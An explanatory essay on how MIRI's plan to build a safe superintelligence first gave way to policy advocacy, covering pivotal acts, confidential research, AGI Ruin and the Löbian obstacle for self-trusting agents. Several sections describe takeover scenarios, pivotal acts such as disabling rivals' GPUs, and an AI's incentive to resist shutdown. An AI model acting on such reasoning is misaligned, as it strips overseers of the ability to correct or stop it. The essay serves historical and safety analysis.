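# How deep learning and shorter timelines undermined the plan to build a safe AI first

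## The plan to build a safe superintelligence first, and what it assumed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of the next twenty years, MIRI and the people around it hoped that a careful group would work out in theory how to make a superhuman AI safe, and that someone would build a safe one before anyone built an unsafe one (the build-first strategy). By January 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. People who took part still disagree about what went wrong, and have blamed slow progress in the mathematics, the rise of deep learning at rich companies, racing among those companies,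 and shrinking estimates of the years left before superhuman AI. Judging between these causes requires knowing what the plan assumed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and the research on that problem. Friendly AI was MIRI's early name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it improves itself. Deep learning means training large neural networks by adjusting many numerical weights to reduce error, so that the network learns its abilities instead of having programmers write them by hand. MIRI's early plans instead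 assumed a mind whose architecture its programmers had designed and understood.

### From a fast AI to a Friendly one

Yudkowsky at first feared nanotechnology more than AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called it the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted a smarter-than-human AI to arrive first. This AI would begin as a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person that repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next improvement. He set 2010 as the target date but doubted that one private team could meet it, since a mind seemed to him too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He therefore proposed that volunteers develop an open-source core, and that a commercial industry sell AI as a programming tool and improve the core along the way.

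He dropped most of this within the year. After MIRI was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the document. He wrote that MIRI did not plan to use open-source development, that the AI industry might be unnecessary, and that a private research team would design the seed AI. His reason was that he understood the problem better, so a team might need fewer resources than he had thought. He cited his own design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2*, in support. The belief that a small group could do the job therefore began with a change in theory, and he offered no working system as evidence for it.

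MIRI (2024) dates its turn to safety to around 2003. By its account, the founders at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, but Yudkowsky then looked into the problem and decided that this was completely wrong. Other sources suggest a less abrupt change. MIRI's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had already spent well over two hundred pages on how to design benevolent goals. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI staying limited or believing something false, because he thought such safeguards fail in the long run.

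His view of the difficulty had probably changed by 2003. In 2001 he still saw no good reason for a Friendly AI, once it existed, to do anything but race to superintelligence.

Around May 2004, Yudkowsky made the goal more specific in a paper called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had more coherent wishes. Such an AI would, in effect, govern permanently. MIRI later called it a "sovereign", to distinguish it from an AI that only answers questions or carries out tasks.

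### Community, then mathematics, then a smaller target

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI put most of its effort into attracting people. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum on rationality that brought in donors and recruits. By the time of MIRI's *Strategic Plan* (2011), the conference drew about 1,000 people and the forum more than 100,000 visitors a month. The plan set out three core strategies: solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, find people and money, and run the organisation better.

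Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed MIRI staff and recorded in his notes from early 2011 that MIRI spent around $500,000 a year, half of it from one donor, the investor Peter Thiel. The theoretical work centered on a question the staff put to him: how can you build something that keeps modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal?

In 2013 that question became the centre of the work. MIRI (2013) announced a shift to the mathematics of Friendly AI, citing Solomonoff's work on induction and von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on rationality as background. The research, later named Agent Foundations, used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs, make decisions and trust its successors. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2014) estimated that perhaps fewer than five people in the world were working explicitly and full-time on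 Friendly AI.

MIRI then narrowed its goal from a sovereign AI that carries out humanity's idealised wishes to a limited AI that could perform a pivotal act, one large action that would end the danger from other AI projects. Once the act had made the world stable, people could take their time over the full problem of Friendliness. MIRI's examples included copying human researchers into computers and running them at high speed, preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, at least for a time, and developing nanotechnology as a route to either. A commenter who recalls discussions inside MIRI mentions another example, melting all the GPUs (the chips that train and run AI systems). The same commenter once suggested using an AI to earn billions of dollars, and was told the act had to be much bigger.

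This change seems to have happened in the mid-2010s, but the evidence here doesn't establish the exact year. In the thread under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), one participant remembers an intentional switch around 2016 but is not confident of the year. Another posted a research summary from an AI search service that dates Yudkowsky's page on "task-directed AGI" to June 2015.

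### Why the order of arrival mattered

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* gives the argument that connects these stages. If the first superintelligence decides the outcome for everyone, then the first one has to be safe, because a safe design that arrives second can't change that outcome, however good it is.

The plan was based on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI that can improve its own design gets better at improving it. A small lead over other projects could then become enormous before they caught up. If the leading AI were hostile or indifferent, humanity might get no second attempt, but a Friendly one could use its lead to stop a hostile one from appearing.

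That last power is essential. Yudkowsky had explained why in 2001 by comparing the creation of superintelligences to turning over a deck of cards. If project after project creates one, each with its own values, most may be harmless, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor. If each new system had a 2 per cent chance of being hostile, for example, there would be only about a 13 per cent chance that none of the first hundred was. He concluded that a Friendly AI would probably have to act as a single underlying authority, a kind of operating system for the solar system, which left people alone but did not let anyone build a dangerous rival. The pivotal act is a more modest answer to the same problem, but it also requires the first safe AI to do something about those that come after it.

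By 2013 MIRI was using the argument to appeal to donors who wanted to do the most good with their money. In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, compared the situation to launching a probe towards solar systems that will soon be permanently out of reach. People on Earth can affect those systems only by affecting what goes into the probe. He suggested that, in the same way, nearly all our influence on the far future must come through the design of machine superintelligence.

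Muehlhauser was careful about how much this proved. In a footnote he quoted a step-by-step version of the case, which Nick Beckstead, who had written his doctoral thesis on the importance of shaping the far future, had suggested to him without necessarily endorsing it. Muehlhauser thought the most dubious and least explored step was the claim that research on Friendly AI is the most promising way to improve how machine intelligence unfolds. Someone could accept that the outcome depends entirely on which kind of AI arrives first and still doubt that a handful of mathematicians can influence which one does.

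The argument also depends heavily on AI improving quickly. If AI systems improve over years and in many places at once, rivals have time to copy the leader, and there may never be a single system able to decide the outcome. Several later disagreements about MIRI's plan are about this assumption.

In 2001, Yudkowsky considered the option of stopping everyone from building AI and rejected it. He argued that saying "we" should give up AI assumes a unity that humanity does not have. Some countries might ban the research, but computers would keep getting cheaper, and the technology would come within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone programmer. He also had little faith in regulation, because he expected legislators to enforce whatever rules sounded reassuring and did not believe that a court could check whether a design was really Friendly. He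 thought the best policy was to pick the technology you want and speed it up. MIRI held some form of this view for two decades before it began asking governments for a halt.

### The plan as a condition on time

Put as an inequality, the plan works only if

time to finish the theory + time to build on it < time until a rival builds AGI.

MIRI's staff reasoned in these terms, though MIRI did not publish the condition in this form. They told Karnofsky in 2011 that their mission was ultimately to ensure that Friendly AI "gets built before" the unfriendly kind. They were therefore reluctant to produce patents or commercial software, because knowledge generally useful for building AGI would also help rivals and bring the deadline closer. Karnofsky was sceptical and thought they could earn some credibility by developing products in harmless areas such as speech recognition.

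Yudkowsky estimated in 2001 that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. On that estimate, if a rival needs ten years to build an AI, an equally able team needs at most eleven to build a Friendly one, and it can make up the difference by starting a year earlier or working a tenth faster. Yudkowsky thought this handicap would be small compared with the ordinary differences in funding and talent between projects.

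But this is the extra time needed to apply a theory that already exists. He treated inventing the theory as a separate problem that might require very deep understanding, and he didn't estimate how many years it would take. If the theory takes twenty years and the design has to wait for it, the team in the example needs a head start of twenty-one years, and no plausible advantage in skill makes up for that. Some of the work could overlap, which would shorten the head start, but nearly all the uncertainty in the plan is still in how long the theory would take, which nobody had estimated.

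The move to a pivotal act makes sense as an attempt to shorten the theoretical work. A limited AI needs less theory than one that governs forever, since its makers can leave the hardest questions about human values until the emergency is over. But the team needs enough of a lead to carry out the act before anyone else has a comparable system. Some at MIRI expected this lead to be easy to get, because they thought the first AGI project would be so far ahead of its competitors that it could run a deliberately limited and inefficient system and still win.

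### Four assumptions

For the inequality to hold, people had to be able to finish the theory soon. In 2001 Yudkowsky had a reason to hope they could, because he believed that, with the computers of the day, creating an AI took more genius than making it Friendly, so anyone who could create one could probably also make it Friendly. He did not expect this to last. More computing power would make AI easier to build without making the theory of Friendliness any easier, so he thought waiting would only make things worse.

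The plan also required that insight matter more than resources. An organisation that spent half a million dollars a year could not outspend its competitors, and its staff told Karnofsky that even the eventual project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million a year, a small sum for an ordinary technology company. Yudkowsky described the intelligence needed to create AI as a line, far above human level in 2001 and slowly sinking as computers improve, with the best research projects as peaks below it. AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. While the line is high, the cleverest team wins, but if it sinks far enough, Yudkowsky wrote, any good hacker may be able to create AI. By his own account, then, the advantage of a small and brilliant group was temporary. If funding came to matter more than talent, he said, safety would depend on how many AI researchers everywhere had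 accepted a workable theory of Friendliness.

Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if computing power became so plentiful that "directed evolution", a blind search through many variants for the ones that perform well, worked as well as intelligent design. Friendliness would then be harder to achieve and would take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would finish ahead of the others. He treated this as the bad case, and thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects "but not a hundred". Deep learning is a different technique from directed evolution, but it also finds solutions through large-scale optimisation and leaves nobody with a blueprint of how they work. This passage comes closer than anything else in the early documents to describing the conditions the plan later faced.

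The plan also assumed that rivals would be slow or open to persuasion. From the beginning, MIRI meant to win over other AI projects as well as run its own. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to take Friendliness seriously. Even so, he recognized that a careful team might want its AI to improve itself in stages, with pauses for inspection, and he advised keeping the pauses short compared with the gaps between projects so that a careless competitor could not overtake it. A closer race would therefore leave less time for inspection.

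Finally, the plan assumed there would be enough time to carry it out. This assumption is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't concern anything MIRI did. In 2013, MIRI's director worried that the world's elites might not take the problem seriously until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be especially hard to develop the mathematics in time. If AI was only one decade away, the plan was in trouble whatever its other merits.

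The four assumptions could partly make up for one another. If every serious rival had agreed to wait for the theory, its slow progress would not have mattered, and if MIRI had had a century to work, its small budget would have mattered less. The plan therefore did not need every assumption to hold fully, but it was vulnerable to a development that weakened several of them at once.

### Who was supposed to build it

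People who were there disagree about whether MIRI intended to build the AI itself. Wei Dai, who has argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since the early 2000s, describes MIRI's plan of around 2013 as building "a world-altering Friendly AI". He first wrote that the AI was meant to take over the world, but softened the wording after others objected. His main evidence is Muehlhauser's remark in the 2013 post that Yudkowsky "usually talks about MIRI in particular — or at least, a functional equivalent" as the creator of Friendly AI.

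Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, remembers the plan differently. He has spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. As he remembers it, the plan was always to make technical progress on alignment, build a public research field around it, and help the people who would face the important decisions think more clearly. He objects to anyone presenting a plan to take over the world as common knowledge. But he knows less about the four or five years when MIRI kept most of its research confidential, and he cannot rule out that MIRI meant to build something then.

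The early documents favour Wei Dai's account. Creating a Friendly AI was MIRI's official purpose until 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that "we've launched a Friendly AI project". In a video posted in 2011, he said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that MIRI was that someone. The same year, the staff told Karnofsky that they were laying the groundwork for a project to build one, and that Yudkowsky hoped to make the connections he would need for a team. But the *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 includes no project to build a Friendly AI, even among the things MIRI would do with an extra $500,000 a year.

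By 2013 MIRI's leaders openly disagreed about its role in building a superintelligence. When they revised the bylaws early that year, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed as a compromise that MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice, and "as necessary, implement" a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. Muehlhauser hoped that implementing one would never be necessary, and noted that few people thought a non-profit had much chance of being first. MIRI (2014) reported that the two men discussed strategy with Karnofsky and others that October. According to the AI-generated summary in Wei Dai's thread, Yudkowsky showed little interest in handing results to an unrelated AGI project thirty years later, and preferred to gather a community that would do the work itself.

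MIRI did set out to build a safe superintelligence itself, and as late as 2013 it kept that option in its bylaws because Yudkowsky wanted to, though its director was inclined not to. None of the documents used here commits MIRI to building an AI after that date or gives up the idea. Much of the disagreement arises because people are describing different years. Wei Dai has said that he means the debate of more than twelve years ago, whereas Habryka's memories begin at about the time it ended. A third participant, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015, recalls an intermediate position in which MIRI would supply the concepts and an AI field close to AGI would use them to make a minimal system that could shut down further AI research.

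Which of them is right makes little difference to the timing condition, because a friendly laboratory using MIRI's theory would have needed it just as early as MIRI itself. Who built the system matters mainly for resources. A plan that relied on MIRI's own staff and budget needed insight to count for far more, relative to money, than a plan that relied on persuading a large company.

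## What MIRI said about why it changed course

By 2018 MIRI saw its job as working out ideas that other people would use. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, wrote *2018 Update* with his colleagues. In it, he said he hoped to clear up the basic confusions about alignment in time to pass the understanding on to whoever was going to build AGI. Less than six years later, MIRI was asking governments to stop anyone from building AGI. MIRI explained its position at each stage, but its explanations changed.

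### The programme that began in 2017

The 2018 post described a line of research that MIRI had begun the year before, alongside Agent Foundations. MIRI wanted to find an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that deep learning uses to adjust a network's weights. Gradient descent can produce a capable system that nobody understands. Soares thought an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made great progress on the robustness of such systems.

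MIRI therefore looked for new low-level foundations for optimisation, meaning the automatic search for good solutions. It wanted a method that applied as broadly as gradient descent but was transparent from the start. The team also tried to find parts of thinking that people could understand, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, and used the code to test their intuitions.

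Soares wanted this work to produce what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He did not expect the work to compete with deep learning on speed or efficiency. As an example of deconfusion, he said that eight plus infinity still being infinity had puzzled him at ten, but by twenty he had learned mathematical concepts that resolved the puzzle. He hoped that alignment would become much easier once someone could state the problem precisely, and that the insight would then spread quickly. Maxwell had similarly condensed hundreds of pages of Faraday's laboratory notes into a few equations that anyone could learn.

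Even if the research had succeeded completely, AI companies would have needed a reason to change a method that already worked. Soares allowed for this in a footnote, suggesting that the easiest way to build an AGI that people could align might also be through descendants of deep learning, using the new theory to work out what to do differently.

MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares gave several reasons, including the time it takes to explain half-formed ideas, but the most distinctive was the danger of helping capabilities research. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for every result, which makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph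 by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two a theory of alignment would resemble. His researchers had also noticed themselves avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely when their discussions were private. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism.

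MIRI's secrecy was in some tension with its urgency. Soares wrote in 2018 that haste was essential and that the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many of his colleagues. But this kind of secrecy matters most when AGI is far away. If deep learning were already close to AGI, new theory would have little time to influence capabilities research, and MIRI would lose less by publishing. Soares acknowledged this, but said that people at MIRI disagreed about timelines and that he would not commit to a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

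Soares also said explicitly that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone. Many other people who worried about AGI were already doing outreach, and he thought MIRI was better at research.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

According to Soares, nobody at MIRI in 2018 expected the new research to end soon. MIRI was still expanding the work in December 2019, when it told donors that its research team would reach 20 people by February and that it hoped to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady. His evidence was mostly a feeling of being less confused each week. He gave the example of realising that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and precedence, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed by how long this had taken, but he expected exciting results reasonably soon.

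People outside MIRI had little more information. That year one of its researchers, Buck Shlegeris, took questions on a public forum in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He described his share of the confidential work as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and doing some implementation.

Twelve months later, the results had not come. MIRI's December 2020 strategy update included Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether it had failed because MIRI had carried out the work badly, because the subject was inherently hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong.

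It matters which of these was true. If MIRI carried out a sound idea badly, a better team might have succeeded, and the failure is weak evidence against the build-first strategy in general. If the subject is inherently hard, any careful group would have had the same trouble. A flawed theory would be worse for MIRI in particular, because the new work had grown directly out of its earlier research. Soares and others still had some hope for the theory, and some staff stayed to try to rescue the project while others left or explored something else. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that there had been less concrete progress than expected, and that MIRI was therefore scaling the work back and looking for new approaches.

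Soares said that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed. He said the field was working under a deadline, so a project that moved slowly enough was worth abandoning for one with a real chance. The original plan had also depended on finishing in time. Slow progress and shorter timelines are therefore hard to separate as causes, because whether research is too slow depends on when AGI is expected. Had Soares believed that AGI was a century away, the same results might have been good enough to continue. He gave no date in the statement, and he did not name any AI system or event that had changed his mind about when AGI would arrive.

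A lack of money does not explain this failure well. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about fifteen times its annual spending in early 2011, although some of that went on moving staff during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave MIRI $4.38 million that year. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it had good support and did not yet have a settled plan to offer donors.

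Because the work was confidential, outsiders can't check MIRI's judgement. They can't tell whether the team came close to a useful result or never had a workable idea. MIRI published other research during these years but warned that it was unrepresentative of the whole. The statement is still fairly credible as an account of what MIRI's leaders thought, because it was embarrassing to make only a year after Soares had told donors he was on a productive track. That reversal also casts doubt on how well MIRI could measure its own progress.

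After the failure, MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and said their next project was unlikely to resemble the work that was popular elsewhere.

### Yudkowsky's case that nothing else would work

In September 2021 Yudkowsky told a group of invited researchers that the situation looked incredibly grim. He had a few ideas to try in machine learning, but they would have required large confidential projects staffed by trustworthy people, and he knew of nobody able to run one. In the opening passage of the published transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Soares puts the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85 per cent. That figure leaves room for AGI to be several decades away, so short timelines alone can't explain the pessimism.

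The following April, Yudkowsky wrote an essay suggesting that, since it was almost certain to fail, people should try to help humanity die with more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On this scale, doubling a one-in-a-million chance counts for about as much as doubling a one-in-a-thousand chance. He wanted to give people a reason to keep working on the real problem even when they did not expect to solve it, and to stop them from relying entirely on comforting assumptions.

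Yudkowsky published the essay on April Fools' Day, which caused some confusion. A colleague explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the pessimism was sincere but that MIRI had not adopted "death with dignity" as a strategy. Not everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. In a survey the year before, five of its researchers gave estimates of the risk that ranged from 66 to 98 per cent.

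Yudkowsky (2022) gave the full argument in June in *AGI Ruin*, which listed more than forty reasons to expect disaster. He said he would accept a powerful AGI without a proof of safety if it did one enormously useful thing and had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But humanity did not have that century of research, and he argued that it could not learn by failing repeatedly, because the first serious mistake with a dangerous system would kill everyone.

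The time limit came from rival AI projects. Yudkowsky supposed that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others could too, so the leader would have to carry out its pivotal act quickly. MIRI had once hoped that a limited AI could do this, but Yudkowsky now argued that no pivotal act was small enough to be safe, because an AI able to stop every rival project would be powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

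Much of the rest of the essay is about deep learning. Training rewards a system for what it visibly does, and Yudkowsky argued that there was no general method for putting a particular goal inside the system or checking that it was there. Engineers would have to train the system while it was too weak to be dangerous and hope that it would still behave well once it was strong enough to kill them.

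He also thought that both of MIRI's designs were out of reach. The sovereign AI, which would act on humanity's idealised wishes, was too complicated to get right on the first try. The limited AI had to be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or switch it off. But a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. MIRI had tried and failed to write a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to bring it about, and Yudkowsky concluded that there was no plan.

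*AGI Ruin* treats rivals and deep learning as central, whereas Soares had mentioned neither as a cause of the 2020 failure. This may be only because Soares was reporting on a single project and Yudkowsky was describing the whole field. But the essay came out eighteen months after MIRI had given up on its main programme, so it is weak evidence of MIRI's reasons for doing so. The worry about opaque systems was certainly older, because it was the reason MIRI had started the programme.

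One sentence in the June 2022 essay anticipates what MIRI did next. Yudkowsky wrote that an agreement among the most powerful companies and countries to hold back would only postpone the time limit, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He mentioned such a halt as an exception and did not propose it.

### Why policy, and why in 2023

In 2023 Yudkowsky told a TED audience that he had started working on the problem two decades earlier so that there would be less of a rush later. "I consider myself to have failed," he said, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023).

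When MIRI announced its new strategy in January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might act.

MIRI had been losing hope for years. Bourgon wrote that humanity's understanding of how to align smarter-than-human systems was far below what it would probably need, and that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress relative to the size of the task. Then OpenAI released the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some of MIRI's staff more than expected. MIRI already had short timelines, and in a poll that autumn most of its researchers expected AGI within ten years. But the models made it seem more plausible to some staff that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances.

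Soares and Yudkowsky went further than Bourgon's main argument required. They believed that before attempting technical alignment, humanity should find ways to enhance human minds, for example by copying them into computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. If they are right, a few more years of research by ordinary mathematicians would not have saved the original plan.

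The new hope came from the public reaction to ChatGPT and to the warnings that followed it. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown of AI development was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in deep learning, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. Bourgon wrote that at the beginning of the year, MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest.

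MIRI therefore set out to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If that was not yet politically possible, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Its public communication mainly supported this aim. Research would continue, but probably as a lower priority.

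The dates suggest that failure in research led MIRI to look for something else to do, and that the events of 2023 led it to choose policy when it did. MIRI gave up on its main research programme in December 2020, but it did not then turn to governments. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better research plans, supporting its older projects on a smaller scale, debating with other researchers and writing up its views. Bourgon said that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, though nobody had made much progress on a technical solution. He still thought that policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but preferred them because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

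The case for policy still depended on pessimism about research. In the discussion under the update, someone answering for MIRI wrote that they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. Several readers disputed that premise. One pointed out that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that conceptual progress often comes suddenly, as special relativity did after physicists had spent decades looking for the ether. Another, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, thought MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident about how hard the problem was.

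In a footnote to the update, MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the decision to rank research below policy and communication. She agreed that pushing for regulation could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's longer-term advantage lay in research and wanted it to hire more people for experimental work. Soares had used the same argument about comparative advantage in 2018 to keep MIRI out of outreach.

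Thiergart wanted technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards and reliable ways to measure whether an AI system meets them. MIRI was addressing the public with largely philosophical arguments, while she wanted to reach government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, who she thought lacked strong technical arguments. She expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation within the next one to three years. Her dissent challenges the conclusion that the change in public mood called for less research, but it does not defend MIRI's earlier research programme or dispute the reasons for giving it up.

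### How the explanation changed afterwards

Within a few months, MIRI described the change more firmly. In April, MIRI (2024) told newsletter readers that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. It said it had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to "hit the brakes" for a very long time. A year later, MIRI introduced the change to readers by saying that trends in the field were "increasingly pointing to disaster".

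The emphasis in MIRI's explanations has moved away from its own research. Its leaders had given up on their main project almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, though the 2025 explanation, read alone, might suggest that the AI industry's recent progress had driven MIRI out of technical work. Both accounts may be accurate about different stages, but the 2020 statement deserves more weight on why the research stopped, because Soares made it at the time. All of these documents are MIRI's own account of itself, so they are good evidence of what its leaders believed, but they can't establish that the leaders were right about how hard alignment is or how soon AGI will come.

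MIRI initially had enough money for the new strategy. At the end of 2024, it was setting up several new teams and had just over two years of reserves.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Their main claim is that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it, and they call for an international halt. In 2018 Soares had not wanted to press MIRI's ideas about alignment on anyone until those ideas were much clearer. The book argues publicly that nobody understands alignment well enough to build a superintelligence.

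Later, in the discussion under its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI told potential donors that its past work was little help in judging its future projects, because it intended to try things unlike anything it had done before. It said the closest guide was the book and the publicity around it.

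## The research record: what mathematical alignment theory achieved

The mathematics that MIRI published before 2017 and the work that followed from it include several interesting theorems, but none of them describes a safe AI that anyone could build. Outsiders can't judge MIRI's confidential research from 2017 to 2020.

MIRI wanted a theory of a reasoner whose goals provably survive self-improvement. It expected an AI to rewrite itself many times, so even a tiny chance of corrupting its goals each time would add up. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, the AI has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rewrites with its goals intact.

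In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) preferred proof to testing as a way to check an AI's changes to its own code. Tests measure average performance on a set of problems and can leave a small risk with each change. A proof adds no new risk, provided its axioms are true. Yudkowsky did not claim that proof would make an AI absolutely safe, but he thought something like it might suit certain kinds of early self-modification, when the AI is changing code inside the predictable environment of a computer chip.

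As *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) recounts, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, a program that rewrites its own code once an internal search has found a suitable proof about the change. Ten years later, MIRI asked whether such an agent could ever have good grounds to trust a successor at least as capable as itself.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only when it can prove that the action is safe in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. The agent can't conclude that whatever the successor proves is true. A person would probably take that step, and reason that because the successor will do only what it has proved safe, whatever it does will be safe.

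Write □φ for the claim that T can prove the statement φ. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ.

Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves ψ, it also proves that it proves ψ, and from these two it proves φ. T can carry out this argument, so it proves that □ψ implies □φ. Now suppose T proves that □φ implies φ. Then T proves that □ψ implies φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. It follows that T proves □ψ, and therefore φ.

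Now let φ be the statement "if the successor takes action b, the result is safe". The first agent can prove that the successor will take b only if the successor has proved φ. To approve the successor, the first agent must get from □φ (the statement that φ is provable) to φ, and by Löb's theorem it can do this only if it can already prove φ itself. Before building the successor, it would have to check every action the successor might take. This defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor, which is to find things its maker can't. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff required that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. They called this requirement the Vingean principle.

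Adding an axiom that whatever T proves is true doesn't help. The axiom would cover false statements too, including "0 = 1", so T would prove that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, which would make it worthless.

The agent could instead use T plus an axiom that T is reliable, while its successor uses only T. The agent can then approve its successor, but that successor can approve only agents with a still weaker system. An agent that starts with a hundred extra axioms of this kind can have a hundred generations of descendants, but they get weaker at mathematics with each generation instead of improving.

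### What the tiling work solved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called their agents "tiling" agents because the same design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor. Their 2013 draft showed technical ways around the Löbian obstacle, including an endless sequence of formal systems in which each can prove the next one sound.

But an agent with endless trust in its successors may never do anything. Suppose it has to press a button at some point, and waiting a second does no harm. It can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Researchers later found a trade-off among these constructions. Some lost proof strength over the generations, while others kept it but were vulnerable to this procrastination paradox.

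The draft also covered deterministic environments that the agent knows only partly. For agents that act on probabilities, it offered only what its abstract called "a very crude extension", and it left open what decision rule such agents should use. This is a large gap, because an agent in the real world can hardly ever prove that an action will succeed. It also had no good rule for agents with limited computing power, which can't find the best possible action. A rule that accepts any action that is good enough is too weak.

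Yudkowsky admitted that the work was very far from how a realistic AI would operate, and defended it by analogy with chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion. But someone who couldn't solve even the unlimited version would be too confused about chess to build a program that plays it well.

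One commenter doubted that Yudkowsky had chosen the right simplified problem. He said you could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules. He argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models, in which case work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a first attempt at a formal model is useful even if it is wrong, because researchers can then say exactly what it fails to do.

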